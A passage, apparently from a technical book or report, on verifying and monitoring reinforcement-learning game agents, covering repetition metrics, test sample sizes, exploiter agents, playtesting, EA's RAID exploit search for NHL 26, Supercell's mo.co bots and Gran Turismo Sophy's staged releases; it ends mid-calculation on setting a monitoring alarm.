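Sestini and colleagues argue that designers need a systematic way to confirm that a trained agent behaves correctly. One workable order is to write down the criteria, run automated matches, compare the results with human play, train exploiters against the frozen agent, bring in playtesters, and then decide whether to release or retrain. Playtesters come near the end so that they don't spend hours on an agent that a program could have rejected. EA and Tencent have described parts of such a check, but the full sequence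 and all the pass marks for the kicking fighter are illustrative.

### Written criteria

Teams can agree more easily on what counts as a fault before they have a trained agent to defend. But developers' informal tests are hard to write down. One developer told Jacob and colleagues that behaviour looks unintelligent as soon as somebody watching a video asks why the AI would do that. Another wanted a bot whose actions make sense, even if they aren't optimal. Both standards are reasonable, but a program can't check them.

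*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests starting with a "negative definition" of human-like play. The designer lists behaviour that people would immediately find unnatural, rather than everything a person might do. Examples include shaking the camera rapidly, spinning aimlessly and repeating small movements without making progress. The last of these resembles a degenerate exploit, and a program can count how often it happens.

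For the fighter, a usable criterion might be that no single attack makes up more than half of its attacks in any match where it attacks at least 20 times. Without that minimum, a fighter that wins with two quick kicks would fail the check, even though this is acceptable play. Blocks need a separate rule, as they do with a repetition penalty.

Criteria also have to cover unnatural behaviour that improves results. Human goalkeepers conserve energy, but EA's learned goalkeeper never tires and could have saved more shots by moving constantly. EA's researchers therefore penalised noisy movement during training. A written criterion could limit how far the goalkeeper moves while the ball is at the other end of the pitch.

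Playing like a person isn't a sufficient criterion. One developer whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed warned from experience that an agent that imitates people without limits can become toxic. Reviews improved at first, but the long-term feedback suffered.

### Measuring repetition

Automated matches produce a log of every move, from which a program can calculate several measures. The share of the most-used move is the number of times the fighter used its favourite move, divided by all its moves. The longest run is the largest number of times it used one move in a row. The entropy of the action mix measures how evenly the fighter spreads its choices:

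H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first move's share of the total, p₂ is the second's, and so on. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. A fighter that uses ten moves equally often has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten moves. If one move makes up 91% and the other nine make up 1% each, the entropy is

−0.91 log₂ 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72 bits

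Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common moves that would have the same entropy. This number is ten for the first fighter and about 1.6 for the second.

No single measure is enough, because each misses some pattern. The table compares four ways of making 100 moves. Its last column shows the entropy of the next move given the previous one.

| Pattern | Share of top move | Longest run | Entropy | Entropy given the previous move |
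|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten moves at random, equally often | about 10% | usually 2 or 3 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| One move at 91%, in random order | 91% | about 25 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Kick and jab in turn | 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ten moves in a fixed order | 10% | 1 | 3.32 | 0 |

The entropies are for long logs, and short logs usually give lower figures. A fighter that repeats ten moves in a fixed order gets perfect scores on the first three measures, but a player who notices the order can predict every attack. Only the last column shows the fixed order, and it requires far more data than the others because ten moves form 100 possible pairs, and a log of 100 moves contains most pairs once or not at all.

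A studio should calculate these measures for each match as well as for all matches combined. If the fighter relies on a single move in each match but changes that move between matches, the combined log can have the full 3.32 bits of entropy even though every player met a repetitive opponent. The studio should also count moves rather than frames. Firoiu and colleagues' Super Smash Bros. Melee agents had high entropy mainly because they pressed random buttons while an attack was already under way.

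The fourth measure is the agent's results against each style of opponent. In the opening example, these are 83% on average but only 20% against the opponent that blocks, so the studio should check the lowest figure as well as the average. It is also useful to break down the other measures by opponent style, because a fighter may vary its play against an aggressive opponent but go back to kicking against one who waits.

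### How many matches to run

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of matches, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent matches is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding a fault, n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). A fault that occurs in 1% of matches therefore takes 299 matches to find, and one that occurs in 0.1% takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers. Rare faults are still worth finding in a popular game, because a fault in 0.1% of matches would affect nearly 700 of Shūkai's matches a day.

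The formula holds only if the studio recognises the fault every time it occurs. If its measures or observers detect it only half the time, finding the 1% fault takes 598 matches.

It also assumes that the matches are independent. If both fighters always take their most probable action and start from the same position, a second match may repeat the first, and 299 identical matches provide no more evidence than one. EA's scripted goalkeeper and expert-written tests are deterministic, so rerunning the suite gives exactly the same score. Automated matches need different starting positions, characters and opponents, and some randomness in the opponents' choices.

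Faults that affect only one character multiply the work. To check each of 400 ninjas for a fault that occurs in 1% of its own matches, the studio needs

299 × 400 = 119,600 matches

At two minutes each, these matches would take about 4,000 hours to play. At the invented hourly rates used earlier for retraining, testers would cost nearly $160,000, while processor cores, each running one match at normal speed, would cost about $80. Zhang and colleagues ran tests of 2,500 matches, equivalent to one match for every pairing of the 50 training ninjas. That is sensible for measuring average strength, but a habit confined to one pairing would have had only one chance to appear.

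The number of combinations to test also grows in racing games. Sony AI took Gran Turismo Sophy from four cars in February 2023 to more than 300 that November, and its *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2023) describes how the team had to broaden its tests until the agent was stable against players of every level in any car. With 340 cars and nine tracks, there are 3,060 combinations, and running 299 races in each would take almost 915,000 races.

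Even a very large number of matches can miss a fault if the opponents never trigger it. Firoiu and colleagues' agent behaved oddly when a player crouched at the edge of the stage, probably because its training opponents had never done so. Suppose 5% of players crouch there, and the agent breaks down in a fifth of its matches against them. The fault would then occur in 1% of all matches, so 299 matches against typical players would probably reveal it. The table gives the number of matches needed with other opponents.

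| Test opponents | Matches with the fault | Matches needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All of them crouch | 20% | 14 |
| 5% crouch, like the players | 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% crouch | 0.02% | 14,978 |
| None crouch | 0% | No number is enough |

A studio gains more from adding a few scripted opponents with odd habits than from running the same matches ten times as often. These opponents could crouch, retreat, do nothing, or use only one attack. The studio should also keep some test scenarios out of training. EA's automated test of 2,000 shots, for example, used a scenario that the goalkeeper had never trained on, with varied shot types and difficulty levels.

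### Comparing the agent with people

A limit on any one attack, such as 50% of a fighter's total attacks, is arbitrary until the studio knows how often people exceed it. Suppose the studio finds that human players exceed it in 1% of their matches. In 2,995 matches, a fighter that repeated itself as often as people do would exceed it about 30 times. Chance would rarely push the count above 45, so a count of 100 would be good evidence that the fighter is more repetitive than people.

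Zhang and colleagues made a more elaborate comparison for Shūkai. Their scoring system has five main measures and relies on human experts to judge behaviour that a player would recognise, for example, whether it made sense to use a skill in a particular situation.

| Measure | Behaviour it scores |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Using the main defensive skill |
| Special | Using the skill that does the most damage |
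| Blitz | Taking the initiative at the start of a fight |
| Counter | Counter-attacking at the start of a fight |
| Attack | Making ordinary attacks without skills |

For each measure, the researchers compared the three styles of agent with experienced players over more than 120,000 matches. They plotted a cumulative distribution, which gives the proportion of results at or below each score. This curve can reveal differences that don't show up in an average, for example if an agent is usually competent but never brilliant.

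The agents had high Counter scores, which reflected their greater caution. Zhang and colleagues think they scored high because they timed the defensive skill more precisely. The agents also relied less on ordinary attacks, which the researchers attribute to the agents' precise use of skills. Other measures showed that the agents made fewer errors, such as failing to carry out a substitution. But they still did worse than people at the very top of the scale.

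Precision is a mixed result for an opponent meant to pass for human. An agent more precise than experienced players is probably much more precise than the weaker players Shūkai usually faces, though the handicaps on the easier levels should narrow the gap.

The scores can also miss exploits, because experts can only score behaviour they have thought of and none of the five measures directly counts repetition. A fighter that always used the same powerful skill at a sensible moment could score well on Special and still be tedious. For Blitz and Counter, a high score seems to reflect a style of play rather than good play, although the researchers treat higher scores as better on every measure. People and agents may also score differently simply because they faced different opponents.

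A rare fault would be almost invisible in the curves. If the agent has a fault with only one of 400 ninjas, and all ninjas appear equally often, the fault affects 0.25% of its matches and can move any point on the curve by at most 0.25 percentage points. A studio would have to plot each ninja separately to see it. The scores also don't measure whether anyone enjoyed the match.

A studio needs play data to choose the right people to compare an agent with. Gotojuch (2025), in *Controlled Design of Human-Like Agents with Context-Guided Learning*, used more than 8.2 million recordings of play from the commercial game 60 Seconds! and grouped the players by estimated skill. He based his agent on the best 7%, tested it against a reference agent, and then compared it with 18,947 players in a standardised scenario. The agent pursued the game's goals competently in situations it hadn't seen before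 but couldn't outperform the human players. Using the same scenario for everyone removes many differences in circumstances, and the skill groups would let a studio compare a beginner-level agent with human beginners. Gotojuch mainly compared performance, so a studio would still need to add measures of repetition.

### Exploiters against the frozen agent

Once an agent has passed the automated tests, the studio can freeze it and train a new exploiter against it to find situations the tests missed. Developers can then use the match logs to see how the agent fails. For example, the exploiter might win by blocking the same kick all match because the agent keeps repeating it, or by crouching at the edge of the stage, where the agent plays badly.

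Studios can learn more from how much practice the exploiter needed, and whether a person could copy its method, than from whether the agent held it to a 50% win rate. Requiring that rate would be unrealistic, since none of Li and colleagues' Street Fighter II agents came close to it.

Suppose one exploiter reaches an 80% win rate after a million matches by reacting within a single frame, and another reaches the same rate after 2,000 matches by repeating a low sweep. Players are unlikely to reproduce the first method, but some will find the second soon after release. To avoid spending time on tricks no human could perform, the studio can restrict the exploiter's reactions, as Fuchs and colleagues did with their NHL 26 agent.

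An exploiter's failure to win is weaker evidence than a success, because the exploiter's own training may have stalled. Training several exploiters from different random starting points gives a better test, although repeated runs can all miss the same things, as EA's baseline hockey runs did.

### What playtesters add

Human testers often miss rare faults because they play so few matches. Ten testers who play ten matches each have a 63% chance of meeting a fault that occurs in 1% of matches and a 10% chance of meeting one that occurs in 0.1%. Testers are much better at judging whether something a program has flagged spoils the game. A studio can therefore ask them to play ordinary matches and to watch recordings of the most repetitive matches.

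Players' opinions of an agent can differ sharply from its win rate. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of AI opponent. One followed a behaviour tree, one used only reinforcement learning, and one combined learned skills with a language model that planned tactics.

| Opponent | AI wins out of 90 | People who found it the most human-like |
|---|---|---|
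| Behaviour tree | 12 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1 | 5 |
| Language model and reinforcement learning | 23 | 9 |

The purely learned opponent won only one game, yet five people considered it the most human-like, and it tied with the strongest opponent for how challenging it felt. Those who explained their choices mentioned opponents that adapted to them, used varied tactics or picked up health when it was low. No opponent, not even the favourite, scored above neutral for human-likeness. With only 15 people, the difference between the favourite's nine votes and the learned opponent's five could easily be chance.

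Studios can also show people pairs of videos and ask which looks more human. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), evaluators chose real people in 74% of the comparisons that included them, the best learned agent in 71%, and an agent trained with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic in 14%. The test clearly separates a conventional agent from a human-like one. But evaluators rejected real people about a quarter of the time, so requiring an agent to win every comparison would hold it to a standard that real people didn't meet.

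The judges also make understandable mistakes. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) describes a similar test with 22 evaluators, one of whom decided that a real person's remote-controlled movement wasn't human because it overshot the target and corrected itself twice. According to *CogniPlay* (2025), judgements are less reliable for less popular games, where most of the available judges may be novices. A studio with a new game always has this problem, and its own testers may be the only experts.

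Testers should play complete matches instead of only watching video, because someone who finds ten seconds of spinning kicks human-like may still hate three minutes of them. They should also play the same opponent on several days. Preferably, they should not know which opponents are trained agents. The group should include both beginners and experts, because the same habit may bother them differently.

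In-house testers can't represent every player. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* recounts that the company retrained Gran Turismo Sophy after these testers objected to its collisions. In July 2021, four of the world's best drivers still beat four copies of the retrained agent by 86 points to 70 and exposed crucial weaknesses. The testers had judged its conduct correctly, but only the strongest opponents brought out these other faults.

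### Release or retrain

Some faults should block a release even if they appear only once, such as a fighter that becomes invulnerable or runs away until the timer expires. Others are a matter of degree. A fighter that repeats itself slightly more often than people do might be acceptable as a beginner's opponent but not as an advanced one. The studio should decide which faults belong in each group before testing, because almost any fault seems tolerable when the release date is close.

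A studio that retrains an agent has to repeat the whole check, as EA's goalkeeper illustrates. Experts identified three scenarios in which the goalkeeper performed badly, and the researchers trained it further on each in turn. Each round took 200,000 steps, compared with 600,000 for the original training. The table gives the goalkeeper's success rates.

| | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
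|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last phase of normal training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Problem scenario 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Problem scenario 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Problem scenario 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

The first round fixed most of scenario 1 but reduced success in scenario 2 from 13.8% to almost zero. The third round raised success slightly in scenario 3 but lowered it by 11 percentage points in scenario 2. The result for normal training stayed within two points of its starting value throughout, so a studio that tracked only that figure would have missed all of these changes. Every fault the check finds should therefore become a permanent test for later versions.

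EA's researchers consider scenario 3 inherently difficult and think 14% is close to the best the goalkeeper can achieve. More training is a poor way to fix such a weakness. The studio can accept it, use a script for that situation, or change the game so that the situation comes up less often.

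## Using learning agents to search a game for exploits

An agent that repeats whatever earns the most reward is useful for testing a game, though it makes a poor opponent. If an animator's mistake makes a ninja invulnerable during a spinning kick, an agent trained to win may find the exploit while the game is still in development. The studio can then fix the animation before players discover the exploit and before training an opponent that would rely on it.

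Such an agent also has no built-in assumptions about how people are supposed to play. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this helps it find exploits. They built a small test level in which one wall had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops characters from walking through things. A scripted bot followed its navigation mesh around the wall and never found the fault. A learned agent, rewarded for approaching its goals and penalized equally for moving away, soon took the shortcut through the wall.

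### Coverage or exploits

A studio can train an agent to maximize coverage, the share of a game's possible situations that testing has reached, or to find strategies that work better than they should. One agent rarely does both well. After 5 million steps of training, Bergdahl and colleagues' agents had spread evenly across the level. By the end of training, they kept to a nearly optimal route that included a shortcut but covered much less of the map.

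Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore rewarded their agents only for novelty. They released 320 agents into a map 500 metres square, with climbable walls, elevators and long sequences of jumps. Their program treated positions within about 5 metres of each other as the same point, and reaching a point earned

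reward = 0.5 × (1 − visits / 500)

The agents earned a reward of almost 0.5 for reaching a new point, 0.25 for a point with 250 visits, and nothing after 500 visits. They covered about 90% of the map in 24 hours, while agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas. They got out through a gap that the researchers had deliberately left in the outer wall, and they also found unplanned faults, including a place where a character got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw it into the sky. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game than a single agent, and in less time.

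Coverage alone would be a poor way to test the goalie in a hockey video game. Suppose the goalie stops 95% of shots from most places but only 30% from one weak spot. An agent that shoots once from each of 1,000 places will score about 50 ordinary goals, and a goal from the weak spot will look like the others. An agent rewarded for scoring will return to the weak spot hundreds of times, but it will probably never find a corner of the rink where players get stuck, because it has no reason to go there.

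The two kinds of fault also differ in how easily a program can recognise them. A program can check for a crash or a character outside the map, but a shot that the goalie keeps missing is harder to detect because it breaks no rule of the game. *Wuji*, an automated tester from 2019, both advanced through games and explored them, and it detected faults using four fixed checks based on 1,349 real bugs. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the games it was evaluated on included two commercial combat games, and it found three new bugs that the developers confirmed.

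Some game-testing agents learn without reinforcement learning. Haller and Moraldo (2021), in *Quickly Training Game-Playing Agents with Machine Learning*, describe a Google system whose agents learn to copy a developer's play, often in less than an hour of training. This suits a search for crashes, which mostly requires a lot of ordinary play. It's less promising for finding exploits, since the agents will tend to repeat strategies the developer already knows.

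### How the NHL 26 search works

EA's playtesters had been looking for exploits in the NHL 26 goalie by hand, and changes to the game or the goalie meant testing again. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find an exploit, but it kept returning to the same one or two shots until someone repaired the goalie. Fuchs and colleagues wanted a search that could continue without waiting for each repair. Their method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), works as follows:

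1. Train a forward against the scripted goalie until it scores on 90% of its attempts or goes 50,000 steps without improving.
2. Run the best version of this agent until it has scored 100 goals. Record the average position of its shots and the most common type of shot as one strategy.
3. Train a new agent from scratch, giving it no reward for strategies similar to any on the list.
4. Record the new agent's strategy as well, and repeat.

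Each agent earns reward for goals, with smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and for taking good shots, as rated by the game's own estimate of the scoring chance. It observes the position, movement and orientation of the puck, net and goalie, as well as its own last eight actions.

Two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions within 2 metres of each other. If the list contains a backhand from the right of the goal, a backhand taken 1.5 metres from that position earns nothing. A backhand taken 2.5 metres from it earns the full reward, as does a snapshot from the same position as the listed backhand. The game's developers helped to choose this rule. A playtester who wants fewer, more distinct strategies can raise the distance to 4 metres without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

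The tester can also start with a list of known strategies, such as good shots that the designers want to keep or exploits they haven't fixed yet. The list stays the same while each agent trains, so the reward does too. Fuchs and colleagues chose this simple design because methods that learn a measure of variety during training can be unstable.

A strategy goes on the list only if it scores at least 10% of the time. A lower rate might mean that training got stuck, and a later agent could still make the same shot work. Leaving the strategy off the list lets that agent earn the reward for it.

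To keep the agent's tricks within human reach, the program lets it act only once every five frames and use only the controller's two sticks and five of its buttons, which perform dekes (feints that draw the goalie out of position). The program also smooths the sticks' movements with a factor of 0.2. If this works in the usual way and applies once per decision, each decision moves a stick 20% of the way from its current position to the one the agent has chosen. When the agent pushes a stick from the centre to the edge, the stick would travel 20% of the way after one decision, 36% after two and 59% after four. This prevents inhumanly sharp movements, but it may also rule out quick flicks that a skilled player could manage, so the search could miss exploits that depend on them.

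### What the search found

The 20 ordinary runs, which took between 16 and 152 minutes each, had found only the snapshot from the left and the backhand from the right. Fuchs and colleagues then ran RAID twice on a single PC, with different random starting points. One search completed 30 rounds in 48 hours, and the other 10 rounds in 14 hours. Each search found both of those shots and eight other strategies in its first 10 rounds.

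New strategies became harder to find as the list grew. In the longer search, each of the first ten rounds produced a strategy that passed the 10% threshold, as did six of the next nine and three of the last eleven. Fuchs and colleagues then ended the search, with 19 strategies recorded.

The rule is based only on the shot, but it also led agents to approach the goal differently. For example, the agents from rounds 12 and 13 shot from almost the same place but skated there from opposite sides because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot.

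When the researchers showed the results of their first search to the development team, six strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found. The search could find them because it used a version of the game from before those exploits were fixed. This is good evidence that RAID can find the kind of exploit that matters to the studio. But Fuchs and colleagues don't say how many exploits the playtesters had found, so six could be most of them or only a small fraction. They also don't report whether any of the other strategies was an exploit the playtesters had missed.

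RAID's main advantage is that it requires less human attention. The playtesters' sessions lasted hours, while a search can take two days, but nobody has to supervise the search. An expert can then review a list of 19 candidate exploits instead of looking for exploits from scratch.

### Where the search went wrong

Some agents scored without shooting, which exposed a mistake in the method. The program initially recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so these goals never reached the list and later agents could earn reward for the same trick again. The published version uses the puck's last position before the goal when there is no shot. Fuchs and colleagues take the mistake as a sign of how hard it is to define an exploit before seeing it.

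Averaging an agent's shot positions can also obscure a strategy. In round eight of the shorter search, the agent learned to take wrist shots from two positions, depending on where it started. About a third of its 100 recorded shots were more than 2 metres from the average position, so later agents could still earn reward for similar shots.

In a more extreme case, an agent might take half its shots from each of two spots 5 metres apart. The average position would be 2.5 metres from each spot, so neither would lose its reward, and the next agent could learn exactly the same behaviour. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters, which would let the program record each spot separately.

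Even with a perfect list of strategies, people would still have to decide which ones are exploits. A shot that depends on skilful positioning can score as often as one that takes advantage of a goalie who always steps the wrong way.

### Checking that a repair worked

If a programmer changes the goalie to stop one of the recorded shots and a new search no longer finds that shot, the change may still not have worked. The search may have missed the shot because training took a different path. Fuchs and colleagues ran two searches against the same goalie, and in round eight each found a strategy that the other never found.

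An invented example shows how weak this evidence is. Say a search finds an unrepaired exploit 60% of the time, and the programmer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the repair worked. If one new search doesn't find the exploit, the chance that the repair worked rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 71%

Three searches that didn't find the exploit would raise it to 94%, but at ten rounds each they would take about 42 hours. A playtester can get a better answer in a few minutes by trying the shot ten times. If the shot used to go in half the time, the tester has only about one chance in 1,000 of missing all ten against an unrepaired goalie.

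The agent that found the exploit can't reliably test whether the repair worked. Its policy depends closely on how the old goalie moved, so a small change to the goalie can make the agent fail even if a person could still score the same way. A new search that starts with the old list is no better, because it gives no reward for that exploit. Fuchs and colleagues therefore leave the final check to playtesters, who imitate the original strategy.

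A new search is still worth running because the repair may have created another exploit. If the goalie now stands further to the left, there may be a gap on the right that the playtester's ten shots won't reveal but a new search might.

Coverage agents can help check some map repairs. Gordillo and colleagues' agents climbed a sloping wall to reach a platform meant to be accessible only by elevator. The researchers adjusted the slope, then used the agents' recorded movements to plot a route to the platform again, and this time the route used the elevator. If the agents have explored the area thoroughly, this is stronger evidence that a repair worked than an agent's failure to find a hockey strategy, although they could still miss an unusual jump.

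Studios can also use fixed tests. According to Frostbite, EA's game-engine group, the company checks the learned goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC 26 with more than 300 "unit-test" scenarios. Developers of a hockey game could save the starting positions and controller inputs for each repaired exploit and replay them after every change. If a replay no longer scores, a person would still need to check the repair, because a player might score by adjusting the timing slightly.

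These checks remain necessary after release because any change to how goalies behave can affect which shots work. NHL 26 update 1.2.0, for example, improved how goalies seal the post, according to the patch notes reproduced by Operation Sports.

### Flying helicopters for Battlefield 2042

EA's shooter developers and the Finnish company Supercell have used learning agents as testers for different purposes. The table compares their work with the NHL 26 study.

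| | NHL 26 | Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space | mo.co |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find ways to beat the goalie | Reach areas that are hard for scripted bots | Balance equipment and find unintended strategies |
| Method | A series of agents, each with no reward for earlier strategies | Learned movement inside scripted bots | Agents trained with varied equipment |
| Reported benefit | Six strategies matched known exploits | Testers gained bots that can fly and move in zero gravity | Designers get results within hours or days |

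Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* that checking the 601 features of the shooter Battlefield V by hand would take about half a million hours, or 300 years of work for one person. EA already used scripted bots called AutoPlayers for much of this testing, but the bots had trouble with helicopters in Battlefield 2042. During development, even expert players found the helicopters very hard to fly, and the flight settings kept changing.

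Gillberg and colleagues replaced only the part of the bot that steers with a learned network. A script still controlled an AutoPlayer on foot, and the network took over when the AutoPlayer entered the pilot's seat. The network earned reward for following the line between points on a route, facing the next point, getting closer to it and arriving. It lost reward for flying sideways or upside down, which usually ends in a crash. They used a similar network to move the character in the zero-gravity sections of Dead Space.

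The aim here was coverage, since a bot that can fly reliably can check whether helicopters reach every intended place without getting stuck. The reward did not favor finding unfair ways to win.

The agents for both Battlefield and Dead Space were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Soft Actor-Critic, which Fuchs and colleagues later chose for hockey, needed less practice but gave less stable results. The Battlefield team could provide the extra practice PPO needed by running 250 agents at once on five servers. Dead Space is a single-player game, and the team could run only seven agents at once.

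Gillberg and colleagues trained the helicopter agents in a flat, simplified level because the full game was too slow and unstable. When they tried to speed up the simulation, parked helicopters fell through the ground. A team that tests this way has to distinguish faults in the game from faults caused by the test. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) warns that bugs in unfinished games can also make curiosity-driven training of coverage agents break down.

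The main result was that EA could add learned movement to a working test system and give it to its testers. Sestini and colleagues cite the project as an example of learned agents testing Battlefield releases in production. However, Gillberg and colleagues report no count of bugs or exploits and no measured gain in coverage, so their work gives little evidence of how many faults such agents find.

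### Supercell's bots for mo.co

Supercell's goal for mo.co, a cooperative monster-hunting game, was closer to EA's in hockey. Ojala's slides for the talk *Balancing Player Experience without Players* (2025) describe using thousands of bots to test new equipment and find strategies that upset the game's balance. The bots never appear as opponents in the released game. Supercell couldn't train them to imitate people because it had too few recordings of play.

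The company runs roughly 1,000 copies of the game at a time on one machine, without graphics. It first trains a general model on all maps with random equipment, then specialises it for one scene, which takes 10–20% of the time needed to train from scratch. During specialisation, a genetic algorithm searches for the best equipment by keeping successful combinations, varying them and testing the results.

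Designers get the results within hours or days, adjust the equipment, enemies or difficulty, and run the bots again. Each content update goes through one or two weeks of these tests. If the bots came to favour a particular item, the developers took this as a sign that it was too powerful, according to PocketGamer.biz's *How Mo.co used AI to test the player experience*. The bots might not reveal a second item that is almost as strong until the designers weaken the first. RAID is meant to avoid this kind of delay in hockey, but the delay matters less in mo.co because changing an item's strength is probably quicker than rewriting a goalie. Ojala's slides don't include the number of exploits the bots found.

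Learning agents can miss a strong strategy. In one game, an item called Squid Blades makes players invisible if they haven't attacked recently, so the best plan is for all four members of a team to sneak past the monsters and go straight to the boss. The bots never learned this plan properly because they also earned reward for killing monsters, so they kept attacking on the way and lost their invisibility. A designer who relied on the bots' results could have judged the item too weak and made it stronger, even though players already had a very good use for it.

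Supercell then tried rewarding the bots only for damaging the boss, killing it and staying alive. Some learned to sneak, but many never found the boss. To help them explore, the company used an entropy bonus that usually faded to zero during training, and a technique it calls "boredom paint", which makes parts of the map less rewarding each time a bot sees them. Boredom paint is much like the novelty reward that Gordillo and colleagues used for coverage. A search for exploits may need some reward of this kind, because a bot has to reach the boss before it can find a way to exploit it.

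Balanced equipment doesn't guarantee an enjoyable game either. Supercell acknowledges that mo.co "quickly gets stale" for most players (PocketGamer.biz, *Supercell says Mo.co unlikely to be cancelled despite major changes ahead*) and has since moved the game back to beta (PocketGamer.biz, *Supercell’s mo.co heads back into beta as studio plans major changes*). The bots' reward depended on fighting and surviving, and boredom with the game would not have lowered it, so these problems aren't evidence that the bots failed.

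## Staged release, live monitoring and retuning

Players had already found the best use for the Squid Blades while Supercell's bots kept missing it. Any learned opponent will face the same kind of players once it is released. Someone will crouch at the edge of the stage, and someone else will race a car that no tester tried. A studio can limit the damage by releasing the agent in stages and preparing corrections in advance.

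### Gran Turismo Sophy's four releases

Sony brought Sophy to players in four steps, which took just under three years.

| Release | Where players met the agent | What it exposed to them |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February to end of March 2023 | Race Together, a special event | Four pairings of car and track, at three difficulty levels |
| 2 November 2023 (version 2.0) | Quick Race | 340 cars on nine tracks |
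| 27 March 2025 (version 2.1) | Custom Race | 19 track options, with a choice of laps, car parts, tuning, tyre wear and fuel use |
| 4 December 2025 (version 3.0) | The Power Pack, a paid add-on | 50 races in 20 categories, some of them 24 hours long |

The 2023 Sophy event was the most cautious release. Sony's PlayStation Blog describes four races of increasing difficulty, each against four Sophy cars of different performance levels. Players could also race Sophy one-on-one in identical cars. In all races except the one-on-one, the human had the better car, according to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023), so Sony could offer a beatable race without making Sophy drive badly. The event also had an end date, so if Sophy had kept ramming players, Sony could have let the event expire instead of removing a permanent feature.

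Sony AI asked players to post their impressions on social media and planned to use the posts to improve the agent and change the missions and races in which people met it. Sony didn't mention telemetry, the gameplay data that a released game sends back to the studio, in either announcement, though it may well have collected some. Posts alone would be a poor sample because people write about spectacular crashes and great races but rarely about ordinary laps.

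Sophy 2.0 expanded from four combinations of car and track to 3,060, but only in Quick Race and with one layout per track. Polyphony Digital kept the regular AI as an option, so anyone annoyed by Sophy could switch back at once. The studio could also measure how often players switch. If players on one track return to the regular AI twice as often as players elsewhere, Sophy probably has a problem on that track.

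With version 2.1, players could alter the agent's car, and testers can't try every tuned version of every car. For example, five tyre settings and five fuel settings (invented numbers) would multiply the combinations by 25. Polyphony then added tracks gradually. Sophy reached the Alsace – Village circuit in June 2025 (PlayStation Blog, *Gran Turismo 7 Update 1.60 available today*) and High-Speed Ring in July (PlayStation Blog, *Gran Turismo 7 Update 1.61 available today*). Adding one circuit at a time is slow, but if complaints rise after an update, the developers know where to look first. After update 1.67, 19 locations still had no Sophy support, five of them dirt or oval tracks (GTPlanet, *Gran Turismo 7 Update 1.67 Now Available*).

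The Power Pack narrowed the audience again, to PlayStation 5 owners willing to pay $29.99. Sophy 3.0 drives in all its races, according to PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4*, so a player who dislikes it can't pick the regular AI. The long races also give rare faults more time to appear. If Sophy made a certain mistake on one lap in 1,000, the chance of seeing it would be 0.5% in a five-lap race and 51% in a 24-hour race of 720 two-minute laps.

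Sony asked for feedback most explicitly in 2023. In its 2025 announcement, Sony AI reports "strong support" from players and continued work with Polyphony on the training, but doesn't say which complaints, if any, changed the agent.

### What to watch in live matches

Studios publish very little about how they monitor learned agents, so the following scheme for the kicking fighter is an illustration. It uses move shares, match results by skill, early exits and player reports.

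The studio can calculate the same measures of repetition for move shares as it did before release. The telemetry has to record the agent's moves, level and ninja, and the version numbers of the agent and the game. Without the version numbers, the studio can't tell later whether a habit began with a new agent or with a patch.

Studios need to break match results down by player skill because the average can stay the same while the agent gets worse for everyone. If the kick starts to overwhelm beginners while experts learn to punish it, the fighter might win 65% of its matches against beginners and 35% against experts, which still averages 50% if it plays equal numbers of each. If the win rate drops sharply within days, players have probably found a trick against the agent and shared it.

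Early exits matter partly because they can hide repetition. The criterion for the fighter counted only matches in which it attacked at least 20 times. If players quit after the eighth kick, their matches aren't counted, so the measured repetition can fall even as the problem gets worse. People also leave because the phone rings or the connection drops, so the studio should compare how often players leave matches against the agent with how often they leave matches between people of similar rating.

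Player reports can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure. Sophy's opponents know they are racing an agent, at least in the modes where they select it. Naruto Mobile's players may not know, since Zhang and colleagues want Shūkai to "avoid detection by the players". Someone who has just lost to forty kicks may therefore report a human opponent for cheating or tedious play. Tencent could check the complaint against its own record of who was playing, but only if a member of staff thinks to look. Secrecy may make the matches more enjoyable, but it deprives the studio of complaints that correctly identify the agent, and players of the choice of whether to face one, which Quick Race offers.

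### Setting an alarm

Suppose 2% of the fighter's matches normally show heavy repetition. The studio wants an alarm that responds to a real increase but ignores ordinary luck. In a batch of 10,000 new matches, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points

A common limit is three standard errors above normal:

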